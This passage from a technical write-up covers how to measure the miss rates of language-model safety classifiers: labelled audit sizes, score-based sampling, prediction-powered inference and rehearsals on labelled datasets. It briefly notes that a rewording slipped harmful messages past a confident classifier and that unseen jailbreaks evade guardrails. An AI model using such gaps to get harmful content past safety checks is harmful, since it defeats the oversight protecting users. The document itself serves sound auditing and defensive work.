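A guarantee about the miss rate itself requires a similar minimum number of labels. Han and colleagues propose a labelled audit for guardrails that may answer "safe", "unsafe" or both. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the answer includes the true label for at least 95% of each class, the audit needs at least 86 labelled examples of each class. With fewer unsafe examples, the procedure puts "unsafe" in every answer, which keeps the guarantee but makes the guardrail useless. If 1% of messages are unsafe, finding 86 unsafe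 ones by random sampling takes about 8,600 labels. Beyond the minimum, halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels.

These calculations assume that the annotators are right. If they mark 0.1% of safe messages as unsafe, 6,000 labels will contain about six false misses, twice the number of real ones. Rechecking every apparent miss would remove most of these with little extra work. Harm that the annotators overlook is harder to correct for. If they overlook a fifth of it, the limit from a clean sample should be a quarter higher.

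### Sampling by score

Annotators can find misses faster by labelling messages that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI chose messages for labelling in three ways, taking some at random, some from those above a score threshold, and some from those scoring closest to 0.5. They report that this found up to 22 times as many undesired examples in rare categories as random sampling. To estimate error from such a sample, a developer has to weight each label by the inverse of the message's probability of selection.

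Suppose the top-scoring 5% of unflagged messages contain four fifths of the running example's misses. Annotators label 3,000 of these messages and 3,000 of the rest, and find about 25 misses in the high-scoring group and probably none in the other. The estimated unsafe share would be 0.42%, about eight times too high, if the two groups were pooled without weighting each by its share of unflagged messages. With weights, the high-scoring group contributes 0.04 percentage points to the estimate, with a standard error of 0.008 points.

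But 3,000 clean labels from the low-scoring group only bound its unsafe share at 0.1%, whereas 6,000 clean labels drawn at random would have bounded the share among all unflagged messages at 0.05%. Sampling by score therefore gives a better estimate of the harmful messages the classifier almost flagged, but a weaker guarantee about those it confidently passed. In an earlier example, a rewording got 45 more harmful messages per 10,000 past the classifier, which was 99% confident they were safe. The low-scoring sample would contain about 15 of those messages, and the high-scoring sample none.

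A two-stage guardrail already sorts traffic into such groups. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refused less than 1% of what it received. Auditors could sample heavily from the messages that the second stage let through, but they would still need to label a random sample of the roughly 94.5% that never reached it.

More elaborate ways of choosing which examples to label can give worse estimates than random selection. Shanmugam and colleagues estimated the accuracy of toxic-comment classifiers using an existing method that chooses examples based on a classifier's predictions. With 100 labels, its estimates were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for labelling 100 randomly chosen examples.

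### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, a technique from 2023, has a model label all the data and uses a small set of human labels to correct it. For an average such as the unsafe share of unflagged messages, the estimate is

human average on the sample + ω × (machine average on all messages − machine average on the sample)

The bracket measures how unrepresentative the sample is, judged by the model's labels. If the sample contains a smaller share of suspicious-looking messages than the traffic does, the estimate goes up. The weight ω depends on how closely the model's labels track the human ones. With the best weight and a large sample, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone, and it remains valid even if the model is poor.

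How much the technique helps with rare misses depends on the model's false-alarm rate. Suppose annotators label 6,000 random unflagged messages and a language-model judge labels millions. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, so its false alarms outnumber the real misses it finds by more than 20 to one. The best weight ω is about 0.04, and it reduces the variance by only 4%, equivalent to about 250 extra human labels. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the variance would fall by 74%, equivalent to about 17,000 extra labels. With the 1% false-alarm rate, fixing ω at 1 would make the variance about 19 times the variance from the human labels alone.

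*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the technique to the true-positive rate (one minus the miss rate), the false-positive rate and AUROC. The researchers tested it on wine, using density as a crude classifier of red versus white. A separate model with an AUROC of 0.996 labelled about 4,500 wines, and they kept the true labels for only 20% to 30% of them.

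| Quantity | Known labels only | With machine labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.214 ± 0.026 | 0.204 ± 0.012 | 0.202 ± 0.012 |
| False-positive rate | 0.097 ± 0.011 | 0.110 ± 0.005 | 0.111 ± 0.005 |
| AUROC | 0.790 ± 0.015 | 0.772 ± 0.008 | 0.775 ± 0.007 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which machine labels roughly halved. Halving them with human labels alone would take about four times as many human labels. But the labelling model was nearly perfect, and red wines were common, making up about a quarter of the total. A sample with only three misses is also too small for the large-sample theory behind these intervals.

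A guardrail's own outputs can serve as the machine labels when estimating its miss rate or false-positive rate, but not its overall error rate. Zou and colleagues show that a model's own predictions cannot make an estimate of its mean squared error more precise, and for yes-or-no outputs the mean squared error is the error rate. The correction uses the disagreement between the guardrail and the machine labels, which is always zero when those labels are the guardrail's own outputs.

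The 2026 paper also covers covariate shift between labelled and unlabelled data. It weights each human label by the inverse of the message's probability of being in the labelled set, or by the inverse of the odds if the target is only the unlabelled data. This suits a sample that a developer chose by score, because the selection probabilities are known. It does not make a synthetic benchmark reliable, because, like ordinary importance weighting, it requires overlap between the two datasets and its weights can become extremely large.

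### Several classifiers and very few labels

A developer with only a few dozen labels might get more from comparing several classifiers. Shanmugam and colleagues assume that unsafe messages produce one joint distribution of scores across the classifiers, and safe messages another. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at each unlabelled message's label, then alternates between fitting the two distributions and using them to update the guesses. Finally, it draws labels at random from the resulting probabilities, computes accuracy or any other measure, and averages over many draws.

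With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the estimates were 5.1 times closer to the truth than those from the labels alone, averaged over five tasks and four measures. The next best method's estimates were 2.4 times closer. On the toxic comment task, where 11% of comments were toxic, the average gap in accuracy changed with the number of labels as follows.

| Labels | Labels alone | With unlabelled data and several classifiers |
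|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.95 points | 2.34 points |
| 50 | 4.03 points | 2.22 points |
| 100 | 2.43 points | 2.14 points |

The method has a large advantage with 20 labels, but most of it is gone by 100. Its gap barely shrinks as labels are added, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the fitted distributions. A simple regression from the classifiers' scores to the labels did slightly better at 100 labels, with a gap of 1.90 points. All of these gaps are about as large as the running example's entire error.

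A few labels help less when harm is rare. The researchers made sure the labelled set contained at least one example of each class, but 20 random messages from traffic that is 1% unsafe would contain no unsafe message 82% of the time. On the hospital-return task, the method estimated accuracy to within 0.45 points, but its AUROC estimates were off by 5.9 points, which is more than half of the models' advantage over chance. The method also assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so it needs labels from the deployment traffic. A new jailbreak that every classifier confidently passes will still look safe, and 20 labelled messages are unlikely to include it.

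### Rehearsing a method on labelled data

Where nobody can label the traffic, a developer can still find out how a label-free method performs on real messages that do have labels. For each available dataset, the steps would be:

1. Hide the labels, after removing unsafe messages until they are as rare as in the expected traffic.
2. Fix every setting, then compute the estimate or bound from the benchmark and the unlabelled messages.
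3. Reveal the labels and record the true error, the missed share, whether the bound held, and how far off it was if it failed.

The first step leaves few unsafe messages. A dataset with 3,000 safe messages would keep only 30 unsafe ones, so the developer should repeat the draw many times and average the results.

Zou and colleagues' wine test was a small rehearsal of this kind. Shanmugam and colleagues ran a larger one, comparing their estimates with held-out labels over 50 random splits of each dataset. But for the main results, both halves of each split came from the same distribution. A method meant to handle shift needs a test on data from a different source, as in CorrectGuard's design, which holds out one dataset at a time.

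The number of datasets limits what a rehearsal can establish, just as sample size does for clean samples of messages. If a bound held on all 13 of CorrectGuard's datasets, its failure rate on similar shifts could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 independent shifts without a failure. Fifty random splits of one dataset don't count as 50 independent shifts, because they share topics, writers and labelling rules.

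Even 59 successes would be evidence only about shifts like those in the rehearsal. Public datasets contain harm that somebody has already recognised and labelled, while the traffic may contain a jailbreak that nobody has noticed. Attackers can also adapt to the deployed classifier, which a fixed dataset cannot reproduce. Failures are more informative than successes, because there is little reason to trust a method on private traffic if it fails on several public datasets.

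Traffic from customers who allow human review would be a better test of the method, because it contains real messages that can be labelled under the provider's own policy. But a law firm that forbids review may use the model differently from those customers. If the firm's own staff labelled 300 random unflagged messages and found none unsafe, they could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the firm's unflagged messages are unsafe, without assuming that its traffic resembles other customers' traffic.
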